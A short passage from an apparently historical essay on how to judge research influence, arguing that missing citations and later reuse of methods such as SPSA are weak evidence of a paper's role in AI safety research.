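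A missing citation is weak evidence that a paper had no influence. Once a method is well known, people cite a standard source or a recent one. Shah and colleagues, for example, cite Madry's work for adversarial training on images. The group's improvements to that method may have reached them through colleagues or code without being cited.

Later use of a method is also weak evidence of why it was developed. James Spall published the gradient-free search method SPSA in 1992, and 26 years later Uesato and colleagues used it to look for hidden failures in neural networks. That doesn't make Spall's paper AI safety research. Methods can also fall short of a safety use that researchers hoped for. In 2018 Leike and colleagues hoped that verification would soon let them check how an agent treats its off-switch. They cited the group's work as a reason for optimism, but eight years later no verifier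 can check this for a large model.
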